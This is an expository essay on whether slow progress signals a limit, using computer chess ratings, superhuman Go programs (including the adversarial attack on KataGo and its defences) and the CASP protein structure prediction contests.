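In May 2023 Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, became the first program to pass 3600 on the Swedish rating list. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gave it a rating of 3610 after 297 games. Ratings on other lists are now much higher. Pohl (2026), who tests Stockfish versions at long time limits, rated the newest one at 3920 in November 2026.

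An Elo rating has meaning only within a pool of players who face each other, so these numbers don't refute Felten. Top engines now play almost entirely against other engines. Only the differences between their ratings matter, so each list needs an arbitrary reference point. Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to make clear that it isn't a human rating. We therefore can't measure the gap between humans and machines by subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from Stockfish's 3920.

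An engine's rating can differ even between lists from the same group of testers. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on a list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3829 on a list for Chess324, which uses a different set of shuffled positions.

Draws distort the rating differences between engines as well as the level of their ratings. If one engine wins two games out of 100 against another and draws the other 98, it scores 51 per cent and leads by only 7 rating points. The weaker engine may be making all the serious mistakes, but most of them don't change the result. If it learned to draw every game, even a perfect player would have no rating lead over it.

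Testers therefore start games from unbalanced openings, which give White an advantage close to the border between a draw and a win. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, with colours reversed. In 39,000 of Pohl's games, White won 36.5 per cent, Black won 0.1 per cent (41 games), and the rest were draws.

Draws still compress the rating scale under these conditions. Stockfish 19 scored 63.1 per cent against Stockfish 16 in 3,000 games, a lead of about 94 points, but 58.4 per cent of those games were draws. In the decisive games it won about 4.4 times as often as it lost, and counting only those games gives a lead of nearly 260 points, almost three times as large. Some testers prefer a scale that leaves out draws, which a contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* calls "WILO", for wins and losses.

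### Have engines levelled off?

We can't test Felten's number on today's rating lists, but we can test the predicted levelling off if we compare ratings only within one pool. On Pohl's list, Stockfish gained 109 points between version 16, released in June 2023, and November 2026, or about 32 points a year. That is slower than the historical 50 points a year, but Stockfish's rating was still rising more than eight years after the forecast.

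The gains also have not shrunk from one major release to the next. The developers report gains of up to 46 points for both Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, each over the previous major release. These are the best results from the developers' own tests, so Pohl's smaller figures are a better guide to the pace. The Swedish list, which uses more ordinary openings, shows slower growth, from 3558 in July 2020 to 3610 in May 2023.

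We can look for mistakes without a rating scale by having two engines play the same opening twice, swapping colors. Two perfect players would always score equally over the two games. Suppose instead that engine A wins with White, but engine B only draws with White. If the opening is a win for White, B failed to convert it. If it is a draw, B lost a drawn position as Black. Either way, B made at least one mistake that changed a result.

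Top engines still lose such pairs regularly. In the superfinal of Season 28 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ended in September 2025, Stockfish beat Leela with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. Stockfish won two of the last five pairs and Leela won one (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025), so at least three of the five contained a decisive mistake by one of the two best engines in the tournament.

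In the final game Leela prepared an attack on the queenside and gave up a pawn to open lines. Leela's evaluation showed no danger while Stockfish's rose steadily, and Stockfish won. Leela lost an earlier pair after running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a software bug.

Stockfish beat a new finalist, Reckless, by 59 points to 41 in the next season's superfinal in April 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of every superfinal Stockfish has won. Stockfish drew 81 of 100 games in early 2019 but only 36 in 2026. Draws fell because the organisers now choose sharper openings. Strong engines draw too often from ordinary ones.

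Several engines are rated just behind Stockfish, and Reckless is slightly ahead of it on the Fischer Random list. These close ratings don't necessarily mean that the engines are all near the same limit, because the leading teams also borrow ideas from each other, which would keep their engines close in strength wherever the limit was. For instance, Stockfish's developers use a Leela network to score the positions on which they train their own network.

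How much engines can still improve therefore depends on the task. If the task is to avoid losing from the normal starting position, the best engines may already be close to perfect, and Felten was largely right. In sharper positions, they still make mistakes that other engines can punish. Beating weaker players is a different task. Many moves can preserve a draw, and a player who chose among them at random would be perfect in Felten's sense but would let many weaker opponents draw. A player who takes small risks to set opponents harder problems could have the highest rating in a pool.

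### Handicaps and solved endings

Engines beat people so reliably that ordinary games no longer measure the gap. A handicap can make the contest close again. In 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against the engine Komodo, which started each with a disadvantage such as a missing pawn. Komodo still won 2.5 to 1.5.

In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo by five points to one when Komodo started without a knight. Developers later trained versions of another engine, Leela, for handicap play, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Fast games favour the machine because people make more mistakes when they have only a few minutes, so these wins don't show that Leela could win with the same handicap in slow tournament games.

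Handicap games can show that people fall well short of perfect play, which ratings can't. A perfect player with an extra knight would win if the opponent had no other compensation. A grandmaster who loses to an engine from such a position has therefore made mistakes large enough to throw away the win and then the draw. This is evidence that chess can be played much better than humans play it, even if the engine is good only at setting problems that people fail to solve.

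We can make a direct comparison with perfect play only in positions with few pieces. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and stored the answers in *endgame tablebases*. A correspondence chess master, commenting on Felten's post at Princeton CITP, proposed switching the tablebases off while an engine plays and then using them to count its mistakes.

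In 2021 Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller compared Leela's play with perfect play in small endings. They found that searching ahead corrected most of the network's mistakes, but not all. This is a rare case in which perfect play is known exactly and a superhuman engine falls short of it. We can't infer the error rate in a full game from this result, because some small endings require long, strange manoeuvres that never arise in practice, while a crowded middlegame offers many more ways to go wrong.

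### Is it only speed?

An engine examines far more positions than a person can, so perhaps it does the same thing faster. The developers of Stockfish 11 estimated in 2020 that, on an ordinary four-core processor, it could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours for 40 moves, the engine would have about seven seconds for all of them, or less than a fifth of a second per move. The estimate did not come from a match, and Stockfish has improved considerably since.

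Even with that handicap, the engine examines far more positions than a grandmaster. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 positions a second on a single processor thread. At that speed, four threads would examine some 360,000 positions in the time allowed for one move, whereas a grandmaster consciously looks at perhaps a few dozen.

But speed doesn't explain the progress from one generation of engines to the next. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997 and was roughly a match for Kasparov. Stockfish 19 is far stronger when examining only about 500,000 a second, because it skips most of the moves Deep Blue would have examined and evaluates positions much better. On the same computer, Stockfish 17 can analyse a game at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality.

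AlphaZero provided similar evidence in 2017, when it beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. Critics objected that DeepMind had denied Stockfish its opening book and fixed its time at one minute a move. AlphaZero also ran on specialised chips, so it did more computation for each position, but its win could not be explained by examining more positions.

The purest test uses no search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the positions and moves. To choose a move, the network scores every legal option once and plays the best, without working through the opponent's replies. In blitz games against people on the website Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there, although Lichess ratings are not comparable with FIDE's.

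Stockfish had used search to produce the training scores, so the network learned from another program's calculations. A human player who studies with an engine benefits in much the same way. The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299, far below its rating against people. Good judgement without search is enough to compete with grandmasters in fast games, but the top engines still need search to keep their current lead.

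## How far from best play were professional Go players?

Go has a unit for measuring gaps in skill, so Go players tried to say how far they were from perfect play, which chess players rarely did. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills its last *liberty*, an empty point directly next to it. If the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with several *handicap stones* already in place. The number of stones needed to make the games even measures the gap in skill.

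A handicap in stones can be converted roughly into points. In an even game, Black moves first and White receives about 7 points in compensation, so moving first must be worth about that much. With a two-stone handicap, Black also gets an extra move, and White gets little or no compensation. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a collection of positions scored by a program, finds that each added stone is worth 12 to 15 points. A two-stone handicap is therefore worth about 20 points, and each further stone adds about 13.

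Go players have long told a story about a leading professional who was asked how many handicap stones he would need against the God of Go. He said three, or four if his life depended on it. Versions of the story name different professionals, so it shows what professionals found plausible but isn't a dated forecast. Three stones are worth about 33 points and four about 46. If a game lasts 120 moves a side, his answer implies that he expected to lose an average of between a quarter and two-fifths of a point per move.

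A better-attributed remark comes from Fujisawa Hideyuki, who won the Kisei, one of Japan's top titles, six times in a row from 1977. He said that if the God of Go understood 100, he himself understood five or six at most. This is compatible with the answer of three stones, though it sounds much humbler, because someone can understand very little of a game and still find decent moves.

Neither answer relied on how fast players were improving. Professionals spend hours reviewing finished games, and the mistakes they find are more direct evidence of how much room they had to improve. But they could only count the mistakes they could recognise.

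### Learning without human games

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Until then, according to Fortune (2016), experts had expected a program to need at least another decade to beat a professional. That forecast did not set a limit on how well programs could eventually play. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

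AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, approached a white stone from above on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the research, recalling that players at first suspected the operator had made a mistake. Teachers had always told them to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line.

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games.

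| Program | Human games in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | Beat Ke Jie, then world number one, 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | No | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | No | Won 61% of games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Zero started with a neural network that played at random. For any position, the network outputs a probability *p* for each legal move and a value *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a sequence of possible moves, giving priority to moves that have led to high values so far and to moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. When the sequence reaches a new position, the network evaluates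 it, and the program uses the result to update the values of the moves that led there.

The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. Because π takes account of what happens several moves later, it is usually a better guide than the network's first impression *p*. The program plays the game to the end, and the rules determine the winner, recorded as *z* = 1 or −1. The developers then adjust the network to reduce

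(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where the sum runs over the legal moves. They also add a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's first impression towards what the search found. The next search starts from a better first impression, so it finds better moves, and these become the next training target.

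This formula contains no human moves. A program trained only to imitate experts is rewarded for repeating their mistakes, but AlphaGo Zero was penalised for a mistake that lost the game, even if many masters had made it before. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games alone. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its first day of training.

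Dharna and colleagues also quote Silver on what happened to *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries. During its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the human joseki, then dropped some of them for sequences that no one knew. Professionals now study and play the new sequences. In this case, at least, the best human patterns could still be improved.

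Self-play has limits, including the size of the network, the computation available and the range of positions that come up when a program plays itself, but human skill isn't one of them. It therefore avoids the abstraction barrier described earlier. However, it depends on rules that decide the result of every game, and few subjects have such rules.

### Sixty-six flat years

Researchers can also use a superhuman program to grade the play of people who came before it. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the estimated chance of winning after the professional's choice with the chance after the program's choice. If the program's move leaves a 48 per cent chance of winning and the professional's leaves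 45, the professional has given up 3 percentage points. They generated 58 billion alternative positions for these comparisons, about 10,000 for each move.

The quality of professional players' decisions hardly changed from 1950 until AlphaGo. *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, a news article about the study, describes it as fairly constant for 66 years. Over that period South Korea and China built professional systems that came to rival Japan's, so a great deal of added effort produced almost no measurable improvement. Anyone who took slow progress as evidence of a ceiling would have concluded in 2015 that professionals had nearly reached it.

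Shin and colleagues found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied the first 30 moves of 25,033 games played between 2015 and 2019 and also found better moves, with the largest gains among younger players. The change came too quickly for a new generation to explain it. Much the same people improved once they had better examples to study, so their earlier flat scores did not mark the limit of what human brains can do.

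The players may only have memorised the programs' openings, so Shin and colleagues also tracked novel moves, which no player in their records had made in the same situation. Novel moves became more frequent after AlphaGo and tended to go with better decisions, which they hadn't before. Players couldn't have copied these moves from earlier professional games, but they could have copied them from a program at home and been the first to use them in public.

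In an essay on this research, the writer Henrik Karlsson reports that about 40 per cent of the improvement in professionals' play came from moves they could have memorised from AI. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than what professionals used to play. If that split is right, most of the improvement came from understanding, or at least from something more flexible than memory.

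As with Regan's use of Rybka in chess, the grading can penalise a move that is better than the program's own. Professionals also now train with similar programs, so some of the rise may come from copying the programs' habits rather than from playing better. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the programs beat every professional in even games and their habits are mostly good. Still, we can be more confident that professionals improved than about how much they improved.

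### What two stones can buy

A few public handicap games between professionals and programs let us compare the current gap with the old story. In January 2018 Ke Jie took two stones against FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, and resigned after 77 moves. Lee Sedol played a retirement match in December 2019 against HanDol, a South Korean program. With two stones, he won one game, after HanDol overlooked that he could capture several important stones, and lost another. In both games he also gave HanDol 7.5 points in compensation, which cancelled more than a third of his advantage.

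Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top-ranked player, had lost an even game to HanDol that January at 18. Aju News reported that he thought professionals of his generation would find it difficult to win even if they worked hard. In July 2026 he played three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play and predicts the final score as well as the winner. He lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

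The conditions favoured Shin Jin-seo in other ways too. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. In the second game he opened with a very long joseki that filled a large part of the board. Both sides can play the best moves in such a sequence, so KataGo had fewer moves left in which to catch up. The newspaper also notes that people tend to avoid fights with a program because they assume it has already worked out any attack it starts.

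The scores give a rough measure of Shin Jin-seo's mistakes. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the final game, puts his starting lead at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99 per cent. He won by 11.5 points, so he lost about 7 more points than KataGo did over the game. He started the second game with the same lead and lost about 14 more points than KataGo, and in the first he lost the whole lead. Any of these differences would have decided an even game. If KataGo also made mistakes, Shin Jin-seo was even further from perfect play. But players with a comfortable lead often give up a few points for safety, so not every lost point was a mistake.

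Shin Jin-seo, who had chosen the two-stone handicap, told 김 (2026) that playing AI without a handicap is still too hard for people. The interview, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, was for a Busan newspaper.

Under an old ranking system described in *Professional Go handicaps*, professionals five ranks apart played with a two-stone handicap. On that scale, the gap between KataGo and the best human is roughly the gap that once separated a master from a fairly junior professional. As with chess ratings, how far ahead the machine seems depends on the scale, because the gap looks modest in stones but enormous in wins.

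These estimates are too rough to show how far KataGo is from perfect play. If perfect play is three or four stones beyond the best professionals and KataGo is two beyond them, KataGo is one or two stones short of perfection. But three games can't fix the gap to within a stone, and the story's estimate was a guess. As in chess, handicap games also reward a program for setting problems that people get wrong, and KataGo learned mostly from games between equals.

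Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, addressed this problem on a small 9 by 9 board by training a program to aim for a high score instead of just a win. The program could play effectively with a handicap and recover from bad positions. A program trained to give stones on a full-size board might do better against Shin Jin-seo than KataGo did, as Leela's handicap versions did against chess grandmasters.

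Games between programs are no substitute for games against professionals. In the forum thread *KataGo* (March 2020), a player tested how many stones KataGo could give to an older program of about professional strength. KataGo won even when giving many stones, but the tester suspected that the result was unfair because the older program played too cautiously when its evaluation put it far ahead. KataGo also needed little search to compete with the older program. With 16 simulations a move to the older program's 8,000, it won about 32 per cent of even games, a deficit of about 130 points by the Elo formula.

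### How a weak program beat KataGo

A player's *average strength*, meaning how well it does against ordinary opponents, can differ greatly from its *worst-case strength*, meaning how well it does against whichever opponent is best at exploiting its mistakes. A perfect player is strong in both senses, because no opponent can force it below the result that best play guarantees.

Lee's single win against AlphaGo was an early sign that a program could beat a top professional in a match and still have weaknesses that a person could exploit. AlphaGo had considered his 78th move in the fourth game very unlikely, and it misjudged the position for several moves afterwards. Players had noticed something similar with much weaker programs. The website computer-go.info, which records games between people and computers, warns that someone who plays the same program repeatedly can learn its weaknesses and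 get better results.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues automated this search in 2022. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play a program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. They rewarded the adversary only for beating KataGo. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

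The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at settings far above human level. Yet it is a poor Go player. *Tech & Society*, a news summary of the attack, notes that even a middling human player could counter its moves, and amateurs beat it easily. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle, because they give each player a single number and always favour the player with the higher one.

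In the main attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and slowly fills its liberties. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. A plausible explanation is that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and counts some of them more than once when the chain closes on itself. Searching further helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions a move.

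People can also use the trick. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, without computer help during play. He also won after giving the program nine stones, a handicap with which a professional would beat anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo in even games three years before Shin Jin-seo, whom PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) describes as the first human to defeat it.

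These defeats show that KataGo is far from perfect, though they don't cast doubt on its lead over professionals in normal play, where such loops almost never arise. KataGo lost even with a nine-stone start, which is worth more than 100 points, because it misjudged a position that a careful beginner could have judged correctly. Self-play had not corrected the mistake because neither copy of the program tried to build the loop, so neither learned that it was dangerous.

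KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such loops to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the original attackers, tested that defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo to beat them. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which compares distant parts of the board directly. Each defence protected against some earlier attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won 91 per cent of games against the first, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most of these adversaries used another version of the loop.

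## What ended the slow progress in protein structure prediction?

Proteins are chains of amino acids, often several hundred long, that fold into particular three-dimensional shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Reading the order of the amino acids is quick and cheap, so biologists have tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence. For much of that time they made little progress on the hardest cases. Then two DeepMind programs, AlphaFold in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020, came close to solving the problem for single chains.

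Nobody can look at a list of 300 amino acids and picture the folded protein, so protein structure prediction has no equivalent of a human chess or Go champion. People design the methods and correct what the programs produce. Human performance here therefore means what the research field had achieved before AlphaFold. DeepMind's team was human too, so the case compares research programmes and tests whether slow progress with one set of methods predicted how far another could go.

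### A contest with hidden answers

Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested their methods in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers find laboratories that have solved a protein's structure, or soon will, but have not published it. They send competitors only the protein's sequence. Most groups have three weeks to predict the structure, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory's structure. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, count 97 research groups and more than 67,000 predictions in the 2020 contest.

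The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and works out what share of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. Two predictions for the same protein might score like this:

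| Distance from measured position | Rough prediction | Accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 Å | 20% | 70% |
| Within 2 Å | 40% | 90% |
| Within 4 Å | 60% | 100% |
| Within 8 Å | 80% | 100% |
| GDT score | 50 | 90 |

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who has competed in CASP, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, those with a roughly correct overall shape about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape about 70. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are also right.

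### Experts, servers and game players

CASP also allows a fairly direct comparison between people and machines, because it distinguishes automatic servers from groups whose experts may intervene. The experts use programs too, but they can choose between candidate structures or repair parts that look wrong. Foldit, an online game that the University of Washington released in 2008, relies more on human skill. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen and earn points for shapes that are more stable according to the game's energy formula. In 2011 they modeled an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for scientists to solve its crystal structure, after more than ten years of failed attempts.

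Experts did better than automated servers for much of CASP's history. On one target in the 2010 contest, the best expert group beat the best server by 70.49 to 66.39, according to the Foldit Wiki. On another, experts and servers scored almost the same, at 65.98 and 66.22. The wiki lists one player's model for that target at 41.95, in 265th place out of 369. Two targets are too few to measure the experts' advantage.

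By 2024 that advantage had disappeared, at least for single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the highest-scoring entrant was a server. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, a study of DeepMind's next version in the same contest, found that manual curation did not significantly improve on the automatic server's results.

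### Ten flat years

Prediction is much easier when a laboratory has already measured a related protein's structure, which can serve as a template. The hardest targets have no such relative, and the best scores on them barely moved for about ten years before 2012 (AlQuraishi, 2018, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*). They rose a little in 2014 and substantially in 2016. The first AlphaFold then raised the average score from about 40 to about 58 (automatic-ally, 2018, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, using figures from AlQuraishi's essay). In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87.0 on the hardest targets and 92.4 on all targets.

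In 2012, researchers had good reason to think that scores far above 40 were possible. Proteins fold in every living cell, and laboratories had measured the resulting shapes, so a correct answer existed. Taking the flat stretch for a ceiling would have meant concluding that computers could not get even the overall shape of such proteins right.

In 2008 CASP added a category for refining rough models because its organisers believed that methods based on known sequences and structures could not reach atomic accuracy without detailed simulation of the physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concede that the 2020 results suggest this was wrong. No refined model that year came near the accuracy AlphaFold 2 reached directly.

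In 2018 AlQuraishi wrote that, if the recent trend continued, average scores on hard targets might reach about 85 in four years, but he saw no strong reason to expect that without new ideas. He later recalled expecting most targets to pass 90 only in the late 2020s. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020. His forecast was reasonable for the other groups, since the next-best one that year was already about where he had expected the field to be in 2022.

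Extending a straight line through the scores of 40 and 58 gives 76 for 2020, 11 points below the actual score. Diminishing returns would have led to an even lower score. After the plateau, progress on this problem sped up until there was little left to gain on the GDT scale.

### How the plateau broke

The first gains came from using related sequences better. Most proteins have relatives in many species, with similar shapes but somewhat different amino acids. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation puts a larger amino acid at position 12, the protein may keep working only if position 80 gets a smaller one. The two positions therefore tend to change together as the protein evolves, so a statistician can infer the contact by comparing sequences.

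Researchers proposed this approach in 1994, but correlations can mislead. If position 12 touches 80 and 80 touches 150, then 12 and 150 may change together even though they are far apart. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20 per cent of the long-range contacts that the best groups predicted most confidently were correct. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that the number of known sequences grew hugely over those years without improving this result. Better statistics, which separate direct from indirect correlations, raised the figure to just under 50 per cent in 2016, and neural networks raised it to about 70 per cent in 2018.

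AlphaFold's 2018 version predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids, not just whether they touched, and gave a probability for each possible distance. It then adjusted the chain until the distances fitted those probabilities as well as possible. Jinbo Xu, an academic researcher, had arrived at distance prediction independently. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas like this and half from sophisticated engineering.

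AlphaFold 2 replaced most of this design. Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to a table of correlations between pairs of positions, but AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences themselves. It uses *attention*, a technique in which a network learns how much weight to give each piece of its input. At each step, its estimate of the structure changes which sequences and positions get the most weight, and those sequences and positions then improve the estimate.

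AlphaFold 2 also learned *end to end*. The 2018 network predicted distances, and a separate procedure then built the structure from them. Those distances could contradict each other, for example by putting A 5 Å from B, B 5 Å from C, and A 20 Å from C. AlphaFold 2 outputs positions in space, so training can adjust every part of the network to reduce errors in the final structure.

This made the program depend far less on having many related sequences. In the 2016 and 2018 contests, scores on hard targets fell when few related sequences were known. That did not happen in 2020, although in DeepMind's own larger tests scores still dropped when there were fewer than about 30 sequences.

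Training took several weeks on 128 of Google's specialised chips, which AlQuraishi called a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem. Superior resources are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other competitors together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, although these were split among many rival groups.

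Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold 2 could not have learned without human work. As PDB-101's *Exploring Structural Biology with Computed Structure Models (CSMs)* explains, it relies on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the program. The 2018 version of AlphaFold also built directly on ideas from other CASP competitors. During the flat years, biologists were collecting the data that a better method would need, although this work hardly raised the scores.

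### The errors in the answer key

Scores for single proteins have an independent limit, because the laboratory structures used to judge predictions are imperfect. Most of these structures come from X-ray crystallography, which requires the protein to form a crystal, and packing molecules together can bend their loose parts. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared structures of the same proteins from different crystal forms and found that a typical pair differed by about 0.6 Å, so no single prediction could match both exactly.

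CASP's organisers consider predictions competitive with experiments at a GDT score of about 90. Above that, according to their 2020 press release (reproduced in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*), the remaining differences between prediction and experiment are about as large as experimental errors, distortions and alternative shapes would produce. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets.

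But 90 is only an approximate ceiling. Kryshtafovych and colleagues support it partly by noting that the best scores on the easiest targets in earlier contests levelled off there. This again infers a limit from a plateau, and AlphaFold 2 then averaged about 95 on the easiest targets. AlQuraishi puts experimental accuracy above 95. The true limit varies from protein to protein, depending on how well the laboratory measured its structure and how much the protein moves.

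Individual disagreements between predictions and experiments are better evidence that predictions had come close to the limit. For one target measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method for studying proteins in solution, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's data better than the laboratory's own structure did. The assessor Daniel Rigden examined 105 amino acids in regions where good predictions still differed from crystal structures. Of these, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. These neighbours, which competitors had no information about, had probably pushed the amino acids out of their natural positions.

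Since then, single-protein scores have hardly improved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had appeared between the two assessments. They attribute this plateau mainly to errors in the measurements, which is consistent with the number of bad predictions continuing to fall while the best scores stayed the same. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target.

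Predictions still have some room to improve. In 2024 the assessors scored predictions for 54 proteins or parts of proteins, and for 21 of them the best prediction was still below 90. Eighteen of those 21 came from proteins at least 500 amino acids long. Large proteins may be harder to predict, but they may also be harder to measure accurately, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

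GDT also misses small improvements. It gives full credit for any position within 1 Å, so reducing an error from 0.9 Å to 0.5 Å doesn't raise the score. Terwilliger and colleagues found that AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from crystal structures by about 1 Å, while crystal structures of the same protein differed from each other by about 0.6 Å. Closing that modest gap could matter to a chemist designing a drug, even if it barely changed a CASP score.

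A limit on accuracy also doesn't restrict how many proteins a program can process. In half a century, laboratories have measured the structures of roughly a quarter of a million proteins and other large molecules. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* contains more than 260 million predictions, about a thousand times as many. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes another atlas, produced by a program called ESMFold2. Many of these predictions are less reliable than a measurement, but most of the proteins have no measured structure.

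### Where the methods still fail

Most proteins work by binding to other molecules, and many change shape as they do so. CASP therefore tests several harder tasks, on which Kryshtafovych and colleagues report much weaker results for 2024:

| Task | Results in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Several proteins bound together | About 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between the chains |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on 3 of 8 targets |
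| RNA without a known related structure | Almost all predictions poor |
| Small drug-like molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3 about 1 Å off in a typical case, with many large errors |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | High accuracy for a previously unknown shape on only 1 of 10 targets |

Scores for protein complexes rose sharply in 2022, when competitors applied AlphaFold's methods to them. The rise in 2024 was smaller, and easier targets may explain part of that rise. Nobody has measured the highest achievable score for this task, though Kryshtafovych and colleagues think it is probably above 0.8.

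Better results are possible on most of these tasks, because the best prediction from any group was more accurate than the leading group's. For example, AlphaFold 3 placed some drug-like molecules badly, but at least one group had an accurate answer for almost every target. A program that could reliably pick the best existing prediction would therefore do better than any current entrant, without a new way of generating structures.

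A 2024 experiment also estimated the best score that any prediction could reach. Twelve groups predicted how water and ions arrange themselves around a piece of RNA, and the estimate was based on how closely two separate laboratory studies of that arrangement agreed. The predictions fell considerably short of that score. Some of the shortfall may come from differences between the simulated and real conditions, such as radiation damage to the sample.

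A shortage of data plausibly caused many of these failures. Single proteins have by far the most training data and the best results. Neural networks still did no better than older methods on RNA, and the Protein Data Bank added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the lack of data is probably the main reason, though they allow that RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

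Programs that predict how antibodies bind lack a different kind of data. An antibody and the virus it binds have no long shared history of compensating mutations, so comparing related sequences does not reveal where they touch. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two ways around this, generating very many candidate structures or using a network that depends less on such comparisons. The most successful group in 2024 combined many AlphaFold candidates with an older, physics-based method for fitting molecules together. Collecting more sequences would not fill the gap, but more measured structures of antibodies bound to their targets might help a program learn which surfaces fit.

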